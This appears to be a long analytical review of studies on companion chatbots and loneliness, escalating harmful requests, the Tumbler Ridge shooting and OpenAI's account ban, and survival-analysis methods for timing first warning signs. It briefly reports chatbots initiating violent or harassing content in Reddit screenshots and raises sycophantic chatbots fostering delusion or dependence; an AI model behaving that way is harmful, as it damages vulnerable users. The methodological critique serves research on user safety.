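Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four waves. In each wave, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

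The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use four months later, and greater use in turn predicted more isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

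The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. A single question is more vulnerable to chance variation than a longer scale, but Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, and a score that rarely changes may be slow to show harm. They also found that events such as moving house or a breakup did not predict more chatbot use, so those events are a less likely explanation for the link. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. More than half the participants also missed at least one wave, and people who were doing badly may have been more likely to drop out.

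*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, found even less sign of lasting harm. People who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being at a single point in time, but the link between use and well-being through loneliness disappeared in the analysis of change over time. Using ChatGPT for programming predicted lower well-being later, and loneliness didn't explain it. The study covered seven kinds of use, so one such link could easily be a coincidence.

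### Evidence that chatbots help

Some experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an account of a seminar at the Thai business school, describes work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than other common technological remedies.

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel better for a while even if it doesn't make them less lonely in the long run. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones did. The improvement shrank over the month and did not carry over to general mental health. A person might still reasonably value half an hour of relief, as long as it doesn't replace something that would help more.

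Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the personal ones made no difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

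Surveys of existing companion chatbot users also show mixed results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, problematic use and social network size did. This fits the idea that the same chatbot can suit one person and harm another, but a single survey can't show whether these factors influence loneliness or are influenced by it.

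### Who donates their chats?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. The causal claim in Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, is stronger than a single survey can support.

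Zhang and colleagues wanted to check people's answers against their chats, but only 237 participants donated any. Donors had to install a browser extension and upload a file, for which they received $20, and they could choose which conversations to share. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports that donors were more likely to be single, had used the platform for longer, confided in chatbots more and had lower well-being. Donors were probably lighter users, as the supplement's table and caption indicate, although its text describes them as heavier users.

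Selective donation can distort a study's results as well as make its sample unrepresentative. Suppose people donate data either because they are proud of their AI companion or because they are unhappy and want researchers to know. Donors without a companion will then be mostly unhappy. Donors with a companion will seem happier by comparison, even if having one makes no difference to well-being among users as a whole.

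Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which works roughly as follows:

1. Using everyone in the survey, the researchers estimate each person's chance of donating from facts such as age and gender. The model turns these facts into a score, *z*.
2. For each donor, they calculate φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*). Here Φ(*z*) is the estimated chance of donating and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. The result is larger for less likely donors. It is 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance of donating and 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance.
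3. They include this number when predicting donors' well-being from their chats. If unlikely donors are unusually unhappy for reasons the survey missed, the extra term should absorb that unhappiness, so that the model doesn't attribute it to companionship.

After this correction, people with a larger share of companionship conversations still had lower well-being. But the correction works best when something affects whether people donate and has no other connection to their well-being. Zhang and colleagues used the same variables (gender, age, relationship status and time on the platform) to predict both donation and well-being, so the correction relies heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. It also can't recover the conversations that donors held back.

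Future studies could offer randomly chosen people a larger payment for donating their chats. The payment would affect who donates but should have little effect on how happy people were when they took the earlier survey, as the correction requires.

### Could these trials detect rare, severe harm?

These trials were far too small to measure rare harm. If one user in 10,000 developed a severe delusion or dependence within a month, a trial of 981 people would have a 9% chance of including at least one such person, and the British trial of 2,028 people would have an 18% chance. If a more sycophantic chatbot doubled that risk, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

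The trials were also short. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. Micky Small spent about ten hours with Solara in a single day. A longer trial would raise an ethical problem, because researchers who saw a participant becoming delusional would have to step in. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout.

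Chatbot companies have enough users to run a much larger test. A company that expects a new model to be less sycophantic could release it to a random half of its users first and compare how many people in each half show lasting signs of dependence or delusion over the following months. It would also have to count people who stop using the chatbot.

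## Do users' requests grow more harmful over time?

Some users probably do make more harmful requests over the months, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude excluded people who showed malicious intent, and only two of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' logs repeatedly expressed violent thoughts. Most of the relevant evidence comes from screenshots posted online, studies of extremists, and one mass shooting.

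### Four explanations for the same log

Suppose a user asks in March how detectives identify a murder weapon, in April what sentence a first-time killer usually gets, and in May how long police take to reach a remote farmhouse. The questions seem to be moving towards a plan, but they show escalation only if the user became dangerous during the spring. The user may instead have meant to hurt someone all along, be curious about what the chatbot will answer, or be writing a crime novel. The user's other conversations could help distinguish these explanations.

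| Explanation | Supporting evidence from other conversations |
|---|---|
| Fixed harmful aim | The same real target or goal appears in the earliest conversations. The requests become more detailed, but their purpose stays the same. |
| Curiosity or testing | The user tries many unrelated forbidden subjects, rarely follows them up, and comments on how the chatbot reacts. |
| Fiction | The same characters and plot recur, the user revises drafts, and the questions fit the scenes. |
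| Worsening intent | Earlier conversations show no interest in violence, or show the user rejecting it. Later ones add a grievance against a real person and talk of acting on it. |

An aim the user has had from the start is the hardest to distinguish from worsening intent, because the user can go months without mentioning it. Evidence from outside the chat, such as a threat made to a friend, may then be more useful than another hundred messages.

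*Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan et al., 2025) describes three "warning behaviors" that earlier researchers looked for in extremists' writing. Leakage is telling others of an intent to do harm, fixation is an obsessive focus on a cause or target, and identification is associating oneself with a militant ideology or persona. A novelist's chat log might show fixation on a murder for a year but should contain little leakage in the novelist's own voice. If a user shows none of the three behaviors in the first six months and then shows them one after another, worsening intent becomes more likely.

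The explanation for a user's requests can also change over time, as it did for the participant in Moore and colleagues' study whose fiction writing turned into a delusion. Researchers should therefore judge each period of a user's record separately instead of labelling the user once.

### Harmful chats shared on Reddit

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected screenshots of companion chatbot conversations posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used an image-reading model to transcribe more than 30,000 of them with about 90% accuracy. An OpenAI moderation classifier then scored each message from 0 to 1 for self-harm, violence, harassment and sexual content. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one message scored above 0.5, which the researchers counted as extreme.

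People tend to post whatever is shocking or funny, so this figure is not the share of all companion chats that are extreme. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this. When they sorted the comments under posts with harmful chatbot messages, the largest theme was humour, which suggests that a lot of the material was entertainment. In one of their examples of violence, the user announces having murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot replies, "You monster!" This is much more likely to be play than a sign of violent intent.

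To find out who introduces extreme content, the researchers looked for the first message to score above 0.5, which they call a first spike. They conclude that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue", but their counts, totaled in the table, support a weaker claim.

| First spikes | Users, turn 1 | Chatbots, turn 1 | Users, turns 2–4 | Chatbots, turns 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |
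| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |

On the first turn, users had more first spikes than chatbots in every category. Over the next three turns, chatbots had more in every category except self-harm, and over all four turns they had more for violence and harassment. If the researchers counted each party's first spike separately, as their description suggests, many of the chatbots' spikes after the first turn may be replies to something the user had started, but the counts don't show how many.

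The first turn is also only the first one shown in the screenshot. The dialogues averaged 5.47 turns, so the earlier conversation is usually missing. If a chatbot insults a user and the screenshot begins with the user's angry reply, the user will seem to have started the fight.

Chu and colleagues also plotted the rate of first spikes by month. Users' sexual and violent language rose sharply from early 2023, and harassment rose soon after. These increases could reflect a change in the mix of users, because the forum for Character.AI had grown quickly in late 2022, so they don't show that any individual escalated.

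Even if the same people keep posting, the rate could rise because they change what they post. Imagine a user who has 100 chats every month, five of them extreme. In January she posts one extreme chat and four ordinary ones. By June she has noticed that extreme chats get more attention, so she posts only that month's five extreme ones. The extreme share of her posts has risen from 20% to 100%, although the extreme share of her chats is still 5%. Chu and colleagues recommend that future studies use complete histories volunteered by users.

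### Two studies that followed people into extremism

Researchers studying extremism have followed individuals for longer and have tried to separate selection, where people seek out groups that already suit them, from influence, where the groups change them.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical patterns in individual trajectories toward extremism*, tracked 91,781 users of the social network VKontakte who belonged to at least one group supporting Islamic State (ISIS). From January 2015 they recorded which groups each user joined. They treated a ban by the site's moderators as the sign that a user had reached a high level of support. Moderators banned 7,707 of the users, or 8.4%.

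People who joined many extreme groups were more likely to be banned, but most were not. Moderators banned 1,413 (28%) of the 5,032 people who joined ten or more groups that moderators later shut down. Bans also depend on how hard moderators work. If they had worked harder, the apparent rate of radicalisation might have risen without any change in the users.

The calculation by Cao and colleagues doesn't support their claim that joining groups raised the probability of a ban from 1.3% to 8.4%, an increase that would be strong evidence of influence. To get the 1.3%, they divided the 1,206 banned people who had joined no later-banned group during the study by all 91,781 people, including the joiners. They should have divided by the number of non-joiners alone. If there were about 14,400 non-joiners, their risk was also 8.4%, and joining made no difference.

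The people moderators banned soonest also tended to keep joining the same type of group. The researchers explain this with a model in which each choice may copy a recent one. That would fit influence, with each group leading to the next. But the study can't rule out selection, because a similar pattern would appear if people had different tastes from the start and stuck to them.

Lahnala and colleagues scored Reddit posts by how closely they resembled 89 statements from questionnaires on extremism and related traits. They compared 82 people who joined forums for incels, or "involuntary celibates", where misogyny is common, with 100 general Reddit users.

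Future members of incel communities already used more extreme language than the comparison group up to 12 months before first posting there. A program using scores for this language could tell the two groups apart slightly better than chance ten months in advance (AUROC above 0.6) and quite well three to four months in advance (about 0.9). After people joined, their scores did not clearly rise further. The researchers' graph shows a plateau, although elsewhere they describe a slight increase.

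This points towards selection, because most of the change came before the forum could have responded to anything these people wrote. Influence is still possible, because other forums may have affected them earlier, and they may have read the incel forums for months before posting. The sample also includes only people who stayed active there for at least 10 of 12 months, so it leaves out anyone who soon lost interest.

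The plateau is also only an average. Lahnala and colleagues describe one user who, five months before joining, was mildly anxious and frustrated about dating. Three to four months after joining, the user was blaming society and writing about women in dehumanising terms, and by six to ten months the posts were vengeful and violent.

A chat log usually begins when someone starts using the chatbot, so it lacks a baseline like the year of earlier posts in the incel study. If a man's chats become more violent over his first three months with a chatbot, the change may have begun long before he started using it. Researchers could ask participants for older social media posts as well as their chats, and check whether violent language increased faster after they started using the chatbot.

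### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The main facts about the account come from OpenAI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI shut the account down in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". An earlier company statement, quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, described the kind of misuse as "in furtherance of violent activities".

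Van Rootselaar opened a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to the first account, in a letter published by the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert them.

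Other claims come from lawsuits, and no court has yet tested them:

- One suit says that OpenAI's system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).
- British Columbia alleges that the reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports.
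- Plaintiffs quoted by Courthouse News allege that Van Rootselaar used the second account to go on planning gun violence, including a mass-casualty attack, and to get a kind of therapy.

*Mother Jones* has described some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, but it relied on unnamed sources. Much of this should soon be easier to check. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge has ordered OpenAI's logs made public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

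The public facts don't show whether Van Rootselaar's intent worsened over time. She may have been planning an attack in June 2025, or she may have been preoccupied with violence then and decided to act months later. Some of her early messages could also have been fiction or curiosity. The complete logs might show when she first mentioned a real target and whether ChatGPT encouraged her, but they can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

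O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, means and time, and that the company would report the June account if it were found today. She also promised better detection of banned users who return. In April, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only across several conversations. In May, it began giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context from earlier chats. OpenAI reports that safe responses in its tests of harm-to-others cases improved by 52% with one model, but this again measures only the chatbot's replies.

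OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Even a rising count would be hard to interpret, because looser criteria would produce more referrals from the same conversations.

### How bans, refusals and second accounts distort the record

A ban can split one person's escalation across two accounts, so that neither account's record looks like escalation. This table shows the share of an invented user's messages that ask for something harmful. The company bans the first account at the end of March, and the user opens another.

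| | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 1% | 4% | 8% | | | |
| Second account | | | | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The first account seems to belong to someone who got worse and then left, and the second to a new user whose requests are harmful but steady. A system that compares each account with its own earlier level would find almost no change in the second, even though this person has been in a worse state for four months.

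Bans also make averages look better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users escalate during a year and the company bans them all, while the other 990 stay the same. A researcher who compares only the accounts active in both January and December will find no escalation.

Refusals can raise or lower the count of harmful requests. If a chatbot refuses and the user asks three more times, the log contains four harmful requests, whereas a more permissive chatbot would have answered the first and left only one. Switching to a stricter model can therefore suddenly raise the count even if users want the same things as before. The user may instead turn to a rival chatbot, which lowers the count and looks like recovery. Researchers can reduce the first problem by counting separate occasions instead of messages and by recording which requests the chatbot refused. They can't fix the second without data from other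 chatbots.

A newer safeguard will create another break in the data. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. This may well prevent harm, but it will also shorten violent conversations and leave gaps in paused users' records. A researcher who doesn't know about the pauses could mistake those gaps for a loss of interest.

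Companies could help by giving researchers the date and reason for every ban and pause, and by linking accounts they believe belong to the same person. These links can be wrong, however. For example, two brothers who share a computer might appear to be one user, and if the younger one starts asking about weapons, the combined record will show an escalation that neither went through. Researchers could run their analysis with and without the linked accounts to see how much the result depends on them.

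## How can survival analysis time the first serious sign?

Users' records vary widely in length because some users are banned, some pause and some lose interest. One record may cover two years and another three weeks, and most end without anything alarming. Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods for such data. Medical researchers first used it to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, but it can time any event that has happened to some people and not yet to others. Even short records are useful, because if a user left after three weeks without a serious sign, researchers know she went at least that long without one.

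### The event, the starting point and the clock

The rule for dating the event should give the same date no matter who applies it. The onset rule used earlier for Ines would work. It sets the date at the first of two weeks in a row with at least 2 of 5 conversations flagged. A single flag would be a poor choice because almost any heavy user will eventually have one from a false alarm.

Any such rule imposes a cutoff on a gradual change. Doctors who study psychosis face the same problem, and *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* calls the point of transition "necessarily arbitrary". It also cites a North American study in which 27 of the 33 people who had passed that point still met the criteria for psychosis a year later. Researchers could test a chatbot rule the same way, by checking how many of the users who meet it are still in a worse state months later.

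The clock usually starts at a user's first message, but that depends on the question. To find out whether a new model is dangerous, researchers might start everyone's clock on the day the model was released.

The results of a survival analysis depend on whether time is measured in days, messages or active days. Suppose one user sends 10 messages a day and another sends 100, and each shows a first serious sign at message 1,000. The heavy user reaches that point on day 10 and the light user on day 100, but their times are identical when measured in messages. Days suit a safety team that wants to know who will need help soonest. Messages suit a researcher who wants to know whether one chatbot's replies are riskier than another's, but this measure misses any harm a chatbot does by getting people to write more. Counting active days is a compromise between the two, but it treats use on seven Saturdays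 the same as use through seven consecutive nights without sleep.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many steps AI agents take before making a claim that ends their run. Counting steps works well for software because nothing happens to it between steps.

### The hazard and the Kaplan-Meier estimator

Let *T* be the time from a user's start to the first event. The survival function, S(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*), is the probability that a user has had no event by time *t*. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time *t* among users to whom it has not yet happened:

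h(*t*) = P(*t* ≤ *T* < *t* + Δ*t*, given *T* ≥ *t*) / Δ*t*, as the interval Δ*t* shrinks towards zero

With monthly data, this becomes *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of users at risk (those still present and event-free at the start of the month) and *d* is the number of them who have a first event during that month.

Suppose a company follows 1,000 new users for three months. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll assume users leave only at the end of a month.

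| Month | At risk (*n*) | First events (*d*) | Leave afterwards | Hazard (*d*/*n*) | Estimated share still event-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 | 394 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 600 | 6 | 194 | 1.0% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 400 | 6 | | 1.5% | 96.9% |

The last column is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival function. It multiplies together the chances of getting through each month without an event:

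Ŝ(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

The hat on the S marks an estimate, and the small numbers are months. After three months the estimate is 0.994 × 0.990 × 0.985 = 0.969, so the estimated risk of a first event is about 3.1%. Yet the company has seen only 18 events among 1,000 users, or 1.8%.

The difference comes from the people who left. Their records are censored, meaning that observation ended before any event. The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that people with censored records would have gone on to have events at the same rate as those who stayed. This is reasonable for someone who signed up a month before the study ended, but much less so for someone who chose to leave.

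### A rising hazard without escalation

The hazard in the example more than doubles, from 0.6% in the first month to 1.5% in the third. With six events a month, this could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2% to 1.3% in the first month and from 0.6% to 3.2% in the third. But if a company with millions of users found the same percentages, it might conclude that the chatbot becomes more dangerous the longer people use it.

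It could be wrong if, for example, 200 of the 1,000 users are vulnerable and all keep using the chatbot, while the other 800 have no risk and many lose interest.

| Month | Vulnerable users at risk | First events | Their hazard | Users with no risk | Hazard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 800 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 194 | 6 | 3.1% | 406 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 188 | 6 | 3.2% | 212 | 1.5% |

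The totals match the first table exactly, but the vulnerable users' hazard stays near 3% throughout. The overall hazard rises because vulnerable users make up a growing share of those who remain.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is also wrong in this population. If everyone had stayed, the 800 who left would still have had no events, and the three-month risk would have been 1.8%. Statisticians call such departures informative because leaving is related to a person's risk.

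The true risk could also be higher than 3.1%, because people who are getting worse may leave when they enter hospital, lose access to a phone or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. If all 588 people who left after the first two months had gone on to have an event by the end of the third, the risk would be 60.6%. The company's records are therefore compatible with any risk from 1.8% to 60.6%, and only information about the people who left can narrow that range.

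Online communities provide good evidence that different kinds of people leave at different rates. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2026) studied newcomers to r/conspiracy, Reddit's largest conspiracy forum, in 2019. It compared people who first posted between the financier Jeffrey Epstein's arrest in July and his death in August with people who first posted in the month after he died, when the forum reached Reddit's homepage. A newcomer counted as having left after 30 days of silence up to the end of the year. Kaplan-Meier curves showed that the earlier arrivals stayed longer, whether or not their first post was about Epstein. The researchers suspect that the homepage brought in casual visitors who soon left.

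In a study of harm in such a forum, the people left in the later months would therefore be mostly committed members, and the hazard might rise for that reason alone.

A company could look for the same problem by contacting a random sample of people who have left. It could also give extra weight to users who stayed but whose earlier messages resembled those of people who left. Weighting corrects only for recorded differences, so the sample of people who left would be more convincing.

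### When is leaving a competing event?

A competing event prevents the event of interest from happening. Death is the clearest example. Quitting the chatbot can also be one, depending on how researchers define the event of interest. If that event is a first serious sign in the company's logs, quitting for good is a competing event because the person can no longer have one there. If it is a first delusion, wherever it occurs, the person can still have one after quitting, so their record is censored when they quit.

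To treat departure as a competing event, researchers calculate the cumulative incidence. For each month, they multiply the share of the original users still at risk by that month's hazard, and then add up the results:

(1.0 × 0.6%) + (0.6 × 1.0%) + (0.4 × 1.5%) = 1.8%

This is the right figure for a company deciding how many cases its reviewers will have to handle. It is a poor guide to which chatbot is safer, because a dull chatbot that most people leave in the first week will have few cases even if it harms many of those who stay. To compare safety, researchers need the risk among people who keep using each chatbot. They should therefore treat departure as censoring, then test how much the answer changes if the people who left were more or less vulnerable than those who stayed.

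Dropping out of a study also doesn't mean that someone has stopped using a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so the study recorded their later use as zero. The 743 who didn't respond may have quit, carried on as before or become seriously ill, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as having quit.

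### Young people at high risk of psychosis

Psychiatrists have used these methods for years to follow young people who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or a family risk combined with declining health. *ITAlian partnership for psychosis prevention (ITAPP)* (Fusar-Poli, Minichino and colleagues, 2021) combined the records of five Italian centres. Of 205 people with follow-up data, 37 (18%) developed psychosis. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the five-year risk was almost three times as high, at 51.9%, because most people were followed for much less than five years.

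The last column below, calculated from the published estimates, gives the risk during each year among people who had reached its start without psychosis.

| Year | Estimated risk by the end of the year | Risk during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 21.8% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 26.2% |

The apparent surge in risk in the fourth and fifth years is uncertain because half of the group had less than 429 days of follow-up. The later figures are therefore based on few people, and the 95% confidence interval for the five-year risk runs from 36% to 70%. People who are still attending a clinic after four years may also be the ones who never got better. The mix of centres changed over time too. The Perugia centre opened only in 2018, so almost nobody from there can have been followed into the fourth year, whereas in Pavia, the oldest centre,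 most transitions came in the third and fourth years.

The late surge in Italy is probably not typical. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* cites a meta-analysis, based on a larger body of evidence, that put the cumulative risk of transition at 14% after one year, 25% after three, 29% after four and 35% after ten, so the risk each year is highest early on.

Pelizza, Catalano and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Antecedents in Adolescents at Clinical High Risk for Psychosis*, followed 170 adolescents at high risk in Parma for two years. Those who had seen a mental-health specialist before were less likely to leave the service (38.9% compared with 53.3%) and more likely to develop psychosis (16.5% compared with 7.2%). The evidence for the difference in leaving is weaker than the paper suggests, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08,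 not the 0.045 given. If the difference is real, people with milder problems may have felt able to leave, or some of those who left may have developed psychosis without the service's staff finding out.

### Comparing users with the Cox model

The Cox proportional hazards model estimates how the hazard differs between kinds of user:

h(*t*, given *x*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x*s are facts about a user, such as age or whether the user chats at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). The baseline hazard h₀(*t*) is the hazard for someone whose *x*s are all zero, and it can rise or fall over time. Each β measures the effect of one fact, and exp(β), or e raised to the power β, is that fact's hazard ratio.

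Suppose 250 of the 1,000 new users chat mainly at night and account for 3 of the first month's 6 events. Their hazard is 3/250, or 1.2%, compared with 3/750, or 0.4%, for the others. The hazard ratio is 3, so β is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Estimating β doesn't require the baseline hazard. Each time an event happens, the model compares the user who had it with everyone else at risk at that moment. Suppose 250 night-time users and 750 other users are at risk, and the hazard ratio is 3. Each night-time user then has a 3/(250 × 3 + 750 × 1), or 1 in 500, chance of being the first to have an event, and each other user has a 1 in 1,500 chance. The baseline hazard would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels. Fitting the model means choosing the β that makes the observed events most probable.

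*Time-to-event modeling of subreddits transitions to r/SuicideWatch* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) used a Cox model to predict how soon Reddit users would post in a forum for people thinking about suicide. The study analysed more than 61,000 posts by 751 people. Earlier posts in a self-harm forum were associated with a hazard about 9% higher. But the model ranked users by risk barely better than chance. Its concordance index, the probability that it gives the higher risk to whichever of two users posts in the suicide forum sooner, was 0.51, and guessing would score 0.5.

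Everyone in that study eventually posted in r/SuicideWatch, so it can't show which users are likely to do so. Applying the same restriction to the 1,000 users would leave only the 18 who had an event. Their hazard would rise from 33% (6/18) in the first month to 50% (6/12) in the second and 100% (6/6) in the third, regardless of what the chatbot did. Morrin and colleagues risk a similar error when they suggest that danger may emerge with sustained use, based on the median of 12 months' use in their reports of harm. Without unharmed users for comparison, those reports can't show whether the hazard was higher in month 12 than in month 1.

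*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) included people who never posted in a mental-health forum. Of the 6,337 users found through general forums such as r/movies and r/Cooking, 766 (12.1%) later posted in one of ten mental-health forums. A Cox model using the wording of people's earlier posts had a concordance index of 0.763. In a separate group who had all reached a mental-health forum, wording was a weaker predictor of how soon they did so, with an index of 0.698.

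This design is much better, but the 12.1% isn't quite the share of ordinary users who seek help. The researchers found people through recent posts in June 2026, so they missed anyone who had sought help and then left Reddit or died.

### When the hazard ratio changes

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that each hazard ratio stays the same over time. If chatting at night tripled the hazard in the first month and made no difference afterwards, the estimated ratio would fall somewhere between 1 and 3 and be wrong for every month. Researchers check the assumption with Schoenfeld residuals, which measure the gap between a characteristic of the person who had each event, such as how often they chat at night, and its expected value under the model. If the gap drifts over time, the hazard ratio is changing. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, three of the five measures of posting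 behaviour failed this test.

The proportional hazards assumption failed more widely in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (Cheng, Quelle and Hale, 2026), which grouped 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracies on X into separate claims and timed how long each claim lasted before 30 days of silence. Nearly all the features of interest violated the assumption, so the researchers switched to an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much a feature stretches or shrinks the time to the event. For example, claims whose meaning had shifted most in their first day lasted 27% longer than claims whose meaning had not shifted. This model has its own assumptions, including a fixed shape for the hazard. In a study of chatbot users, it may be simpler to keep the Cox model and estimate separate hazard ratios for the first month, the next five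 months and the time after that.

### Users who were already active

Many chatbot records begin partway through a user's history. Suppose the company had started keeping logs only in the third month. It would see 400 users with a hazard of 1.5%, and if it treated them as new users, it would overestimate the first month's risk by a factor of 2.5. It would also miss the 12 people who had already had an event.

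The remedy is to let users who joined before the logs began enter the calculation late. If the logs begin in March, someone who joined in January counts as at risk only from her third month onwards. This requires knowing when each user joined and leaving out anyone who had their first event before the logs began, because a later event could be mistaken for their first.

Reddit data often doesn't show when a user started. The r/conspiracy data began in January 2019, so a member who had last posted in 2018 would look like a newcomer. These returning members were probably more common among the earlier arrivals, which may partly explain why that group seemed to stay longer. Reddit also gives researchers at most 1,000 of a user's posts and 1,000 of their comments, so the most active users seem to have started later than they did. *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction* (Abedi Firouzjaei,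 2022) avoided the problem by using the complete history of three question-and-answer sites from their founding. Donated ChatGPT histories can also show when a person started, as long as they haven't deleted conversations or switched accounts.

### Exposures that change over time

People rarely use a chatbot heavily from the first day, and the time before heavy use begins is easy to misclassify. Suppose that 200 of the 400 users who reach the third month become heavy users as it begins, and that these 200 have 3 of that month's 6 events. Both halves then have a hazard of 1.5%, so heavy use makes no difference.

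Suppose a researcher labels those 200 as heavy users for all three months. They contribute 600 months of observation and 3 events, a rate of 0.5% a month, while everyone else contributes 1,400 months and 15 events, a rate of 1.1%. Heavy use falsely appears to halve the risk, because users had to get through the first two months without an event to join the heavy group. Epidemiologists call those two months immortal time.

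The correct method is to count each person as a light user until the day heavy use begins. *Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption* (2025) applies this method to lawyers who started using their firm's AI assistant at different times. After first using the assistant, senior lawyers became regular users of another tool, Copilot, at 1.51 times the previous rate, and junior lawyers at 1.23 times. The lawyers chose when to start, so growing enthusiasm for AI could explain why they took up both tools. Similarly, heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of mania. Counting heavy use only from two weeks after it begins would reduce this problem, but would miss any harm done within days.

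The study of conspiracy claims may contain the immortal-time error. Claims that ever changed their cast of actors lasted almost three times as long as claims that never did, but a claim that ends after two posts has little opportunity to change. The 27% figure is more trustworthy because the researchers measured the changes behind it in the first 24 hours, then followed only claims that lasted beyond the first day. The two results concern different kinds of change, so the error may not explain the whole gap between them.

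Information from the future can also enter a model in ways that are harder to notice. Ahmed and colleagues left the number of days since a user's last post out of their main results because it revealed the outcome, since people who reached a mental-health forum had by definition just posted. But a more flexible model, built from many decision trees, still reached a concordance index of 0.941, relying mostly on a user's total posts and posts per week. Dividing total posts by posts per week gives the length of the user's record, which is close to the time the model was supposed to predict. The researchers attribute the high score to complex interactions between features, but this leak is a simpler explanation. A fair model would use only what was known about each user on the day of the prediction.

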